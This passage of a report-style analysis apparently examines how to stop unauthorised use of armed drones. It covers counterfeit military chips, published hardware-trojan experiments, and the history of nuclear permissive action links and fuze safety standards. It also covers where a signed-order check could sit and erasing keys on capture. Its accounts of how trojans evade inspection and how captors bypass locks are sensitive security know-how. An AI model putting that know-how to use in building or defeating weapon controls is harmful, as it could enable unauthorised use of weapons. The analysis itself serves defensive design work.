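The inquiry doesn't include a contamination rate because it lacks figures for how many parts the military bought and how many fakes went unnoticed. Many probably went unnoticed or unreported. In all three cases the committee examined in depth, the Department of Defense didn't know about the parts until the investigation. Government and industry filed only 271 reports in two years with the database for sharing such discoveries.

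The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the market by setting up a fictitious company, joining two online trading platforms and buying 16 military-grade parts. Investigators ordered seven obsolete or rare parts, five parts with dates after production had ended, and four parts whose numbers didn't exist. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that none was legitimate. An independent laboratory judged the first 12 to be suspect counterfeits, and the other four couldn't be genuine because no such product existed.

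GAO warns that the sample can't show how common counterfeits are, because the investigators chose from the lowest bidders and asked for parts that honest dealers would struggle to supply. But an army that keeps a weapon for thirty years will eventually need obsolete parts too, so the test is still a reason to watch for counterfeits when repairing old gates.

All seven obsolete or rare parts failed the laboratory's visual inspection, and six failed when the laboratory opened the package and examined the silicon, but all seven passed the solderability test. These methods mostly detect wear, relabelling and the wrong materials. A newly made trojan chip could have the correct markings and the correct metal in its leads, and pass them all.

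More recent evidence comes from Russian drones. *Western Chips Power Russia's War*, published by the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of the Western-branded parts are genuine and legally produced, and that the rest come from grey channels, including counterfeits and extra chips that contract factories make without permission. CEPA attributes the estimate to unnamed "Ukrainian experts" and doesn't explain how they reached it. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production*, which reports on a visit to Washington by Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, also says that most parts are genuine and some are counterfeit, but gives no percentage.

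The 30 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many chips would fail. An unauthorised extra chip may be physically identical to a legal one. Investigators also often identify a chip's maker by its markings, which counterfeiters copy. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* describes an August 2026 wreck whose chips were identified this way.

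### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction p of a large delivery is bad and an inspector examines n chips chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a contaminated chip when 1 per cent are contaminated, an inspector must test at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1 chips, which rounds up to 299. For a contamination rate p, the number needed is approximately 3/p.

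In a finite delivery the number is slightly lower, because each good chip the inspector removes makes the remaining ones more likely to be bad. For 10,000 chips, one per drone, the numbers are:

| Bad chips among 10,000 | Chips to inspect for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Detecting contamination is practical when 100 chips in the delivery are bad, even if inspection destroys every chip it examines. If only ten are bad, inspection would use up a quarter of the delivery. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in a thousand, which would mean ten chips here and give only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent contamination.

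The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the chips. In one case from the Senate inquiry, a Chinese supplier picked 18 memory chips and sent them to the American distributor of L-3 Communications, a defence contractor. The chips passed, and the supplier then sold the company more than ten thousand, which turned out to be counterfeit. Testing 18 randomly chosen chips would have given a 95 per cent chance of detection only if at least 15 per cent of the delivery had been bad. Because the supplier chose the samples, their passing was almost no evidence that the rest were genuine.

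Sampling is most useful when bad chips are mixed with good ones, as in a counterfeit delivery or when someone swaps a few chips in a warehouse. A trojan inserted into the manufacturing design normally appears in every chip, so one sample is enough if the inspector can recognise the change. Inspecting more chips won't help if the inspection method can't reveal it.

### Experiments with deliberate alterations

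*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that a trojan can be made by altering only the doping of some transistors, meaning the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The wiring and the outlines of the components stayed the same, so ordinary imaging would miss the change. The paper applied this method to a random number generator design based on Intel's. The output became much easier to guess, yet it still passed the generator's self-test and standard statistical tests of randomness.

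This would matter most in the officials' signing devices, where predictable random numbers could expose an official's share of the key.

*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), by Yang, Hicks and colleagues, describes a processor that was manufactured with a trojan added. The added component could be as small as a single logic gate, and it let an ordinary program obtain full privileges. A varied set of test programs never activated it. *T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against this trojan with wiring arranged so that tampering leaves evidence.

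Inspectors can also photograph a chip under an electron microscope and compare it with the design file. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method by Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and others. They used chips from four manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter finished chips, so they made small changes to the design files and searched for mismatches between the chips and the files.

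The software found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. That is few enough for people to check by hand. The Bochum researchers hoped to catch the changes it missed with cleaner rooms, better microscopes and improved software.

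Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to test whether better equipment would be enough. They averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared cells of the same width that perform different functions. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs were identical in the features the software compares. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library had nearly identical pairs. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same input.

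Their improved method caught every change in the 2023 test, though with more false alarms at 65 nanometres. But that test swapped cells more or less at random, and an informed attacker would swap cells that look alike. To show the consequences, Dorschel and colleagues altered two layouts of an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in one layout and three in the other was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They checked the designs in simulation and didn't manufacture them.

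The 92.5 per cent detection rate therefore can't go into the sampling formula as an independent probability for each chip. If an attacker has used an indistinguishable pair, the inspector will miss it in every chip imaged the same way.

Ordinary testing would probably expose a crude trojan, such as one that makes a gate accept every order, because a tester would see the gate accept an unsigned one. A trojan that waits for a hidden cue is much harder to find. If the cue is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a million numbers a second would need about 290,000 years on average to find it. Dorschel and colleagues note that this kind of trojan needs significantly more altered cells, which makes it easier to detect by image inspection.

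### The ProASIC3 dispute

The best-known claim of a backdoor in a chip sold for military use concerns the ProASIC3, whose logic the customer can program. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented access route protected by a secret key. They said they had extracted the key and that it gave access to functions for reading and changing the customer's programming.

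The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass customers' security and said the internal test facility was disabled in the chips it shipped. Some outside engineers thought the access route was more likely left over from factory testing than planted by a saboteur. The published experiment tested what the route can do. It can't settle why the route was there, and it doesn't confirm the suggestion in some early press coverage that a foreign factory inserted it.

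A forgotten test function that can rewrite a chip could let a captor replace the verification key, just as a deliberate backdoor could. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer how it disables test access, and have a laboratory try to restore that access.

The open literature appears to contain no confirmed case of a hardware trojan in a fielded weapon. The experiments show that trojans are feasible, but there is no basis for estimating how common they are. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, since finding a trojan usually requires destroying chips, and a government that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

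### Trusted factories and split manufacture

The most direct defence is to have the gate made by people the owner trusts. The US defence department accredits suppliers for sensitive chips, with controls on staff, premises and design files. This makes interference by a foreign supplier harder, but the owner still has to trust the accredited factory, and a domestic faction may find a defence contractor at home easier to influence than a factory abroad.

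The file sent to the factory also needs protection. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to it could swap cells without the rest of the factory knowing. They recommend authenticated file transfers, strict access controls and a record of every change.

They also propose that designers avoid using the look-alike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design made the chip 0.013 per cent larger and affected timing and power by less than 0.05 per cent. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer look like the one it replaced. Excluding cells does not protect against a dishonest designer or a change in doping. Microscopy can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

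These methods work best for a custom chip. A drone maker who buys a commercial secure element can't choose the chip's cells and usually won't receive the design file. Inspectors can only compare samples with one another, which won't reveal an alteration present in all of them. A custom chip could also use an older manufacturing process, since checking a signature needs little computing power. In the 2023 test, inspectors found every change in chips from the three older process generations.

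In split manufacture, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper layers. The first factory doesn't see the complete circuit, which makes it harder to find the right place for a trojan. But design tools tend to put connected cells close together, so the first factory can infer some of the missing wiring. A gate also runs published algorithms, whose circuits an expert might recognise.

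Withholding a value the weapon needs until a signed order supplies it also hinders a trojan that skips the signature check. But once a lawful order has supplied the value, the trojan could store it and reuse it without permission.

### Two gates that must agree

An owner who can't verify either of two suppliers can buy a gate from each and connect them in series, so that the firing circuit closes only if both gates permit it. Each gate needs its own verification key, clock and switch. If a single processor combined the two gates' outputs and operated one switch, a trojan in that processor would defeat both gates.

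Suppose each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of delivering a gate that permits an unauthorised action, and each gate has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a valid order. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the failures as independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that an unauthorised action is possible | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 1% | 1% |
| Two gates, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
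| Three gates, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two gates make unauthorised arming much less likely but nearly double the chance that the weapon fails to arm on a valid order. Either supplier could also disable the fleet with a trojan that blocks every order. Using three gates, any two of which can arm the weapon, reduces both risks. The designer can wire their switches as three parallel pairs, so that no separate chip has to count the votes, but this takes six switches and a third supplier.

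The two suppliers also have to be independent in more than brand name. EUCLEAK affected many products because they all used the same Infineon library. Two gates from different companies may likewise contain the same licensed circuit or come from the same factory, so one alteration could affect both.

Separate gates can also end up with different records. If the power fails after the first gate records order 18 but before the second does, the first will reject that order when headquarters sends it again. The officials then have to sign order 19, which a drone without a link can't receive.

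Paired gates help mainly against a dishonest supplier. They add little protection against a captor with a soldering iron, who can bridge both switches with one wire if they are side by side on the same board.

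## Where the check sits: nuclear weapon locks, fuzes and flight software

A captor can bridge two gates with one wire only if both are within reach, which depends on where the designer puts them. An order check can run in the flight software, in the launcher that releases the munition, or inside the munition itself. The longest record of this choice comes from nuclear weapons, which have carried coded locks since the early 1960s.

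### A lock for a weapon with no launch

In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory that designs much of the non-nuclear hardware in nuclear weapons, were adding sensors that kept a warhead from arming until they detected a launch. These sensors couldn't work for demolition charges, which soldiers carry to the target and set off with a timer. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that could sit inside such a weapon and close only on a particular series of electrical pulses from outside, which took the place of a launch.

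In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpit. In one case, the only sign of American control was a lone young sentry with a carbine. Agnew realised that the coded switch, originally a safety device, could also stop an ally or a thief from using a bomb, and this is how the permissive action link (PAL) became a security device.

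In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs on all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, and the laboratories received an extra $23 million for the work. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, presents it as a response to the crisis. The chapter puts the number of weapons then dispersed to NATO commands at 7,000.

Codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve. Later models also limited the number of wrong attempts, accepted separate codes for training and for disabling the weapon, and let crews change the codes in the field. But nearly twenty years after the order, about half the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had four-digit locks.

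### Making a bypass mean a rebuild

The first PALs were attached to the weapon's electrical circuits, and designers soon saw that someone could wire around them. They moved the lock deep inside the weapon, where reaching it meant taking the weapon apart. Some later designs also enclosed the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin, and piercing the skin would do irreparable damage.

In 1961, engineers at the Livermore laboratory decided to pursue a weapon that would become useless if anyone interfered with its lock, rather than attempt an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this was feasible. In the most advanced PALs of the 1980s, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass disabled the weapon until the weapons plant rebuilt it.

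According to an assessment from that decade quoted in *Nuclear Command and Control*, someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed to be unable to detonate it without the code. Such an attacker would be about as capable as the foreign laboratory and the domestic faction combined. However, this was only a belief, and any tests behind it are secret.

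The public record does describe one early test of the first PAL switch, which was noisy, leading engineers to worry that the sound might reveal the code. A National Security Agency facility tried to pick the lock for about two weeks and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the inventor, then found a way to pick it through his own experiments. Stevens concludes that an attacker's deep familiarity with the technology may matter more than independence from the designers. This counts against relying on an outside laboratory that has only a few weeks to test an unfamiliar gate.

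Sandia later set up teams, known as "blackhatters", to attack the designs. The teams had no performance specification to test against, because nobody had defined the threats or the appropriate responses. Anyone who buys a gate today would need to define both before testing it.

The nuclear designers also assumed that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. An enemy with 50 captured drones can do the same and lose much less.

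### Strong links and weak links

PALs guard against people using a weapon without permission, while separate devices guard against accidents. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood) counts 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Several resembled a real attack. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell out and the parachute of one opened, as it would have on a mission.

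Early designers assumed that a fire would melt the solder and break the circuits, leaving the weapon inoperable. Plummer and Greenwood say some of these assumptions had no technical basis, since a damaged circuit can also send power where it shouldn't go. Later designers engineered the failure deliberately.

The parts needed for a nuclear explosion sit behind a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch built into the barrier. It lets energy through only after it receives a particular pattern, often of 24 steps, and most strong links lock after a single wrong step. If each step has two equally likely values, a random signal has about a 1 in 17 million (1 in 2²⁴) chance of matching.

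No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also contains weak links, which are parts it needs in order to explode and that fail early in an accident. A common example is a firing capacitor made of materials that melt in burning jet fuel before the barrier fails.

Weapons generally have two strong links in series, of different types so that a single cause is unlikely to defeat both. Typically, one responds to a deliberate human command and the other to the weapon's trajectory. Analysts credited each link with letting through fewer than one accident in a thousand, so the pair would let through fewer than one in a million if the links fail independently.

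A strong link offers little protection against a thief who knows its pattern, and the US usually doesn't classify these patterns. Sandia used different hardware and different design teams for safety and for protection against misuse. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a PAL should close soon after an authorised order arrives, so that the weapon is ready.

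The resulting rule had three conditions: authorisation from the national leadership, the right physical environment, and a clear command from the officer in charge of the weapon. An order check supplies only the authorisation. By Sandia's reasoning, the check should not share parts with the sensors that detect a launch.

Old aircraft made this scheme hard to follow. The B61-5 bomb had a strong link that had to receive its pattern in flight, but the F-4 fighters that carried it on alert had no equipment to send one. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the pattern on the ground, as late as practicable. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood on alert without one of their two safety features. An army that adds order checks to old platforms will face similar pressure to include a bypass.

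### Always and never

Commanders want a weapon that always works when properly ordered and never works otherwise. Any lock that prevents unauthorized use adds some risk that the weapon will fail when properly ordered. The early PAL equipment confirmed soldiers' fears of this, since its batteries and chargers proved unreliable and Sandia had to send engineers to Europe to help. Stevens reports extreme resentment among some of the military. The services also objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and had "prescribed" changed to "permissive".

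Politics also contributed. *When your security is too secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, says that senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. According to the post, the order arose from worries about host countries and about bases that Soviet-bloc forces might overrun. But *Nuclear Command and Control* says that rogue American officers were the top concern. The military eventually accepted PALs partly because locked weapons could be spread over more bases, where they were harder to destroy or capture in one attack. This is a precedent for Zittrain's warning that locks encourage wider distribution, although here the military was distributing its own weapons to its own bases.

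From the late 1970s, planners also worried that a Soviet strike might kill everyone who could authorise a launch. They responded with a backup system, for use in times of tension, that let certain combinations of officials or field commanders unlock weapons together. This resembles the three-of-five rule, but the total number of keyholders had to be large enough for some to survive a nuclear attack.

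### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Minuteman is an American nuclear missile that crews launch from underground control centres. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the code needed to enable the missiles was 00000000 until 1977, because the Air Force feared delay more than an unauthorised launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) relays a Foreign Policy report that the military told Congress a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman.

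Blair (2015) responded with evidence from technical manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches on the enabling panel normally stand at 00000000. The launch checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual includes a code-entry step. Blair adds that he and thousands of other crew members can attest that the switches stayed at zero throughout the firing procedure.

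He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command, which ran the missiles, wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To make this safe, it removed the enable code from the control centres, so crews would receive it only with a launch order.

The manuals support Blair on the digits, though a switch's normal position doesn't quite prove which code a missile accepted. The official history matters more, if Blair quotes it accurately, because it shows that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed in the room to enable the missiles, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's reported denial concerns only the digits.

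This was not a failure of a PAL, which locks the warhead. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused PALs with "use control systems", which lock the launch. Kennedy's order applied to weapons assigned to NATO, not to missiles in American silos.

With digital signatures, nobody could set the lock to zeros, because the launch crew would hold no code. But officials could achieve the same result by signing open-ended orders in advance and leaving them at every base in case communications failed. The gates would accept those orders as genuine, so whoever held the base could use the weapons. A gate can prevent this by rejecting any order that is valid for longer than a fixed maximum, provided the armed forces can't change that maximum.

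### How a conventional fuze arms

Conventional fuzes sense different launch conditions in different munitions. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing can release one lock and the shell's spin can release another. MIL-STD-1316 requires two independent safety features, at least one of which must respond to something that happens after the munition starts to move. The standard also allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the safety system fails before the arming sequence begins.

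Many newer missiles use an electronic safe-and-arm device, which has no moving barrier. Its detonator contains an explosive so insensitive that it takes a sudden high-voltage pulse to set it off, and the device is safe as long as its firing capacitor is uncharged. Several switches separate the power source from the capacitor. Some close when sensors detect the launch conditions. Another has to keep turning on and off to drive the transformer that raises the voltage, so the capacitor won't charge if that switch sticks in either position.

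MIL-STD-1316 allows electronic logic in the safety features, but only as hardware or as firmware that cannot be erased or altered under any conditions the fuze could survive. JOTP-051, the US services' companion guidance on programmable chips, favors logic fixed at manufacture over rewritable logic. It also encourages designers to use different types of device for different safety features, so that one flaw doesn't disable them all.

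These rules conflict with letting the owner replace a gate's verification key or software, which may be necessary over a weapon's thirty-year life. Designers can resolve most of the conflict by leaving the launch sensors and their fixed logic unchanged and putting the replaceable key in a separate gate that the safety case doesn't rely on.

### Adding an order check to the fuze

The gate's switch would be in series with the existing switches, so the fuze would still require its two launch conditions even with a valid order. A faulty gate could stop the munition from working but could not arm it, because the other switches would remain open.

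The order check should not replace one of the launch conditions, because a signed order could be valid while the munition is still in its crate, and the standard exists to prevent a munition from being armed there.

The position of the extra switch matters as much as the logic behind it. If the switch interrupts a cable leading into the fuze, a captor can bridge it from outside. Placing it inside the sealed module, next to the capacitor, means the captor has to open the module and work on the high-voltage circuit without ruining it. The PAL made a similar move, from the outside of the circuit to the middle of the weapon.

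### Three positions compared

The table assumes that the cryptography is sound and the gate has no exploitable fault.

| Position of the check | Someone replaces the AI | An attacker controls the flight computer | Someone removes the munition and reuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | Works only if the check is outside the replaced software | Fails, since the attacker can delete the check | Fails |
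| Launcher or weapons bus | Blocks release | Blocks release if the launcher verifies the signature itself | Fails, since another launcher can release it |
| Fuze | Blocks arming | Blocks arming | Blocks arming until someone replaces the fuze or its firing circuit |

A check in the flight software is cheap, and the owner can add it to existing drones with an update. It prevents mistakes by an unmodified controller and rejects false orders that outsiders send by radio, but it doesn't stop a captor who loads other software.

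The launcher position covers the release mechanism and the weapons bus, the wiring that carries commands from the aircraft to its munitions. The launcher has to verify the order itself, so it needs its own verification key and must receive the whole signed order. If the flight computer checks the signature instead and then sends the launcher a plain "release" command, an attacker who controls the computer can send the same command.

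Nuclear forces have put checks in the launcher for decades. On B-1 bombers on alert, the PALs were unlocked before take-off, but coded switches in the aircraft blocked release until another code arrived. Minuteman crews also have to enable a missile before launching it, a step that an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. A launcher check suits large munitions that need a particular aircraft or silo, but it is poorly suited to a grenade carried by a quadcopter, because a captor can drop the grenade from another quadcopter.

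The fuze position covers every case in the table, but conventional munitions have a weakness that nuclear weapons lack. Many artillery shells and bombs have standard fuze wells so that soldiers can fit different fuzes to the same body. A soldier can replace a locked fuze with an unlocked one within minutes, so the lock protects only the fuze. To protect the munition, a manufacturer would have to build in a fuze that nobody can remove without destroying the explosive's casing, and the army could then no longer switch fuzes. An army that still stocks millions of ordinary fuzes would gain little from locked ones against a faction with access to its depots.

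None of the three positions controls what a platform does without its warhead, such as ramming a target.

### Spider, a weapon that waits for an operator

The US Army's Spider shows how a conventional munition can depend on a human command. Soldiers place its control units on the ground by hand, like landmines. Each unit can carry several small grenade launchers. Its tripwires only alert a soldier at a remote control station, who decides whether to fire. The soldier can also make the units safe so that friendly troops can pass.

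Spider has the same difficulty as the atomic demolition charge because soldiers place it by hand, so it never undergoes the acceleration and spin of a launch. Designers of such munitions have to rely on deliberate actions, delays and commands instead. A separate US standard, MIL-STD-1911, covers hand-placed munitions.

Spider shows that an army will field a conventional weapon that does nothing until it receives a radio command. It doesn't test the harder part of order checks. One operator can fire it without a group of officials signing the command, and the public descriptions don't show that the munition would resist tampering by a captor with workshop tools.

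The original design also included a "battlefield override", which would have let the tripwires fire the grenades without a soldier's decision. Critics argued that this would turn Spider back into an ordinary landmine, and the Army dropped the feature. Such an override is attractive because, like the bypass switch on the B61-5, it keeps the weapon usable when the normal command path is missing, but it is also the first thing a captor will look for.

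### Objections from fuze engineers

A secure element could probably survive being fired from a gun, which subjects a shell to thousands of times the acceleration of gravity, because guided artillery shells already carry processors and satellite receivers through the same shock. Quartz crystals and batteries are more delicate, which matters because the gate needs a clock to reject expired orders. The gate could check the time before firing, so that the fuze needs only the result in flight. Launch shock is a minor concern for a drone that takes off gently.

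Powering the check is harder because many fuzes have no power until launch, when acceleration or a signal activates a battery. A shell may then be in the air for less than a minute. A small processor can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but the order must already be in memory. Some artillery fuze setters send power and data to the fuze through a coil just before firing. A similar device could deliver the signed order and power the gate while it checks the signature.

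The gate would then have to store its approval until launch, which gives an attacker a new target. If the approval is a single stored bit, one fault could set it. The gate could instead store the approval as a charge that leaks away within minutes, so that an unfired shell relocks. The fuze would then need a new order after any long delay, which a gun crew under fire might find intolerable.

Each added part also increases the number of duds. In an invented example, 95 per cent of munitions would explode as intended without the gate, and the gate wrongly rejects 1 per cent of valid orders. Reliability falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent, which means 95 more failures in 10,000. If the gate runs the test before launch, the crew sees the rejection and can use another munition, but a munition rejected in flight lands unexploded, and the enemy may recover the intact warhead and the gate.

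Certification is the strongest objection. Safety boards in the US services review fuze designs, and a gate that receives complicated messages, performs cryptography and accepts new keys is hard to analyse. If the gate is kept out of the safety case, engineers need to prove to the board only that it can't supply power or interfere with the other switches. Somebody still has to prove that its software is correct, because an error could allow an unauthorised order, and fuze safety boards mainly judge the risk of accidents. The strong-link reviews that Plummer and Greenwood describe had a similar limit, although an independent group with separate management and funding carried them out. A signed-order gate would need a second review by people who try to defeat it.

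### How far the nuclear record transfers

The nuclear record is good evidence that an army can operate with locked weapons. The US has kept PALs in service for more than sixty years, despite early resistance, while keeping weapons on alert. The record is weaker evidence that a lock can survive capture, because no publicly known case tests a modern PAL against an enemy who has held the weapon for months. The PAL's reputation therefore rests on secret tests and on the fact that thieves have never had one to work on.

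Guards account for much of this. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes armed forces around the weapons, surprise inspections, and a rule against approaching a weapon alone. Even so, in 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six live nuclear warheads to another base after several people each skipped a check. The aircraft stood unguarded for nine hours. In those conditions, a PAL has to delay a thief until a search begins. A drone that comes down behind enemy lines has no guards, and its owner can't send a search party.

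Nuclear weapons are also few enough to receive more care than a large drone fleet could. Sandia Lab News (2013) reports that workers completed the 1,000th strong link for the W76-1 warhead, assembling tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. Changing the codes at a Minuteman site can take up to 20 hours and require extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. At up to 20 hours each, changing the codes on 10,000 drones would take up to 200,000 hours. A public verification key makes routine code changes unnecessary, but the gates still need inspection and repair.

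Nuclear and conventional weapons differ most in what the lock protects. A nuclear weapon needs a precisely timed implosion, and someone who damages it while removing the lock may need a weapons laboratory to make the parts work again. Designers can therefore make the lock destroy something the captor can't replace. In a conventional munition, a gate buried in the fuze can force the captor to replace the fuze, and building the fuze into the munition can make replacing it slow and dangerous, but the explosive will work just as well with a new fuze.

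## Erasing keys when capture is near

The most advanced nuclear locks disable the weapon when someone tries to bypass them. Similarly, a drone's electronics can erase keys and other sensitive data, either on command or when sensors detect tampering. This is called zeroization.

### What is worth erasing

The verification key is public, so erasing it protects no secret. Erasure helps only if a gate without a key refuses every order. A gate with an empty key slot may look like a new gate awaiting its first key, and a captor could then load one. The gate should therefore also burn out a one-time link on the chip, so that it can never permit arming again.

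None of this stops a captor who wires around the gate. Erasure can stop that captor only if it destroys something the weapon needs. Suppose the drone keeps its targeting software encrypted, and the gate holds the only copy of the decryption key K. The gate passes K to the processor at each start. Once the gate erases K, the captor can't run the software.

In the design where a signed order supplies a missing value V, the drone has no V to erase before the order arrives. Afterwards, V is in the drone's memory, where a captor could copy it. Erasing V when the drone comes down restores the protection the drone had before the order.

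*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) draws a related distinction for AI chips. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough if an inspector will check it. To guarantee how the chip will be used in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets past the controls. Nobody inspects a captured drone, so it needs the second kind. Visible signs of tampering could still help outside inspectors catch a faction preparing weapons in a depot.

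| Data on the drone | What a captor could do with it | What erasing it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Verification key | Nothing | Closes the gate, if a gate without a key refuses every order |
| K or V | Run the drone as built | Forces the captor to find a substitute |
| Radio keys | Read the fleet's messages or send false ones | Spares the owner from changing keys across the fleet |
| Identity key | Pose as the drone and request a fresh order | Lets headquarters reject the request |
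| Mission data | Learn routes, targets and launch sites | Keeps them secret |
| AI model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | Copy the model or study its weaknesses | Keeps them secret, unless the captor finds another copy |

Overwriting a 20-gigabyte model at 100 megabytes a second takes 200 seconds, which a crashing drone may not have. If the designer encrypts the model, the drone only has to erase a 32-byte key. But the processor needs decrypted weights to run the model, so the drone must clear its working memory too. *DeepFreeze* (2021) studied how an attacker could recover a model from the chilled memory of a Raspberry Pi.

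### The EP-3 crew's half hour

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged plane, with 24 people on board, made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The fullest account of what happened to the secrets on board is the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, completed in July 2001. Edward Snowden leaked it, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The government has released only a censored Navy investigation, which CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* describes.

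The plane landed 29 minutes after the collision according to the review's log, or about 40 minutes after it according to The Intercept. The crew spent the first few minutes after the collision preparing to bail out while the pilot regained control, and only then began destroying material. They left the plane roughly 26 minutes after landing.

The crew threw an estimated 95 per cent of the cipher keys and codebooks out of a hatch, along with two of the six portable computers. Someone had used the metal box of keys as a hammer, and it burst open, so the crew lost time gathering the contents. They attacked computers with a blunt fire axe. They also smashed screens and controls, but the tuners and signal processors behind them survived because they were sturdier and harder to reach.

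Sixteen sets of keys and codebooks remained on board. The crew tore them up by hand, but American experts later showed they could reassemble pieces torn that way. Sixteen cipher machines also remained, with their keys erased but their hardware intact. The investigators considered all the data on three of the four remaining computers compromised. The crew had badly damaged the fourth, but the investigators couldn't rule out that its data could be recovered.

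One of those computers, a laptop with signal-analysis software, was stowed undamaged in the galley. Many of the crew expected to come down in the sea, where they were instructed to let classified material sink if the water was deep enough. Most of them never heard about the decision to land.

The investigators tested the crew's methods by dropping and stamping on similar computers at an Army test centre. None of the three types of computer was damaged enough to rule out data recovery. When China returned the plane, the hard drives of two computers were in fragments, and the investigators concluded that Chinese specialists had copied the data before breaking the drives.

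The U.S. Navy and NSA review names minimal training as the primary cause of the losses. One crew member had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, fifteen had received some instruction without drills, and eight had received none. The plane had no shredder and carried far more secret material than the mission needed, including almost a month of keys for future use. The review concludes that there was enough time to throw everything sensitive overboard. The Navy investigation that CBS News describes says there was very little time and finds no fault with the crew. Both may be right, since half an hour is enough for people who know what to throw out and have practised, but almost none of this crew had practised.

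The damage to American ciphers was low because their designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture the machines. Keys normally changed every day, and the NSA had all but one of the compromised keys replaced within 15 hours. The remaining key, used to authenticate GPS data, was shared by about 250,000 users around the world, and replacing it took until 12 April. Any secret shared across a drone fleet would cause the same trouble, whereas a captured verification key doesn't need replacing.

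A drone can erase a short key in a fraction of a second, without a trained crew or tools. But it still has to detect that capture is coming, which the EP-3 crew partly misjudged, and erase things in the right order. The crew destroyed secure radio equipment early, which ended their attempts to report by one channel that they were going down. A drone that erased its radio keys first couldn't receive any more encrypted commands, including one to erase the rest.

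Erasing keys by remote command has the same weaknesses as revoking an order. An enemy can jam the command, and the officials' signatures may come too late.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

In a tamper-responsive enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure. Typically, a mesh of fine conducting tracks surrounds the circuit board, and a monitoring circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys. Light, temperature and voltage sensors can detect, respectively, an open case, an attempt to freeze the memory, and a voltage dip meant to make the chip skip an instruction. A battery powers the sensors and often the memory that holds the keys, in which case disconnecting the battery erases them.

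Another type of enclosure needs no battery because it generates the key itself. It relies on a physical unclonable function (PUF), a set of small manufacturing differences that a device can measure but nobody can deliberately reproduce. When the device starts, it measures its enclosure, computes a key from the results and uses that key to decrypt everything else. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that this protects a device even when it is switched off. Once the device has computed the key, it has to keep checking the enclosure.

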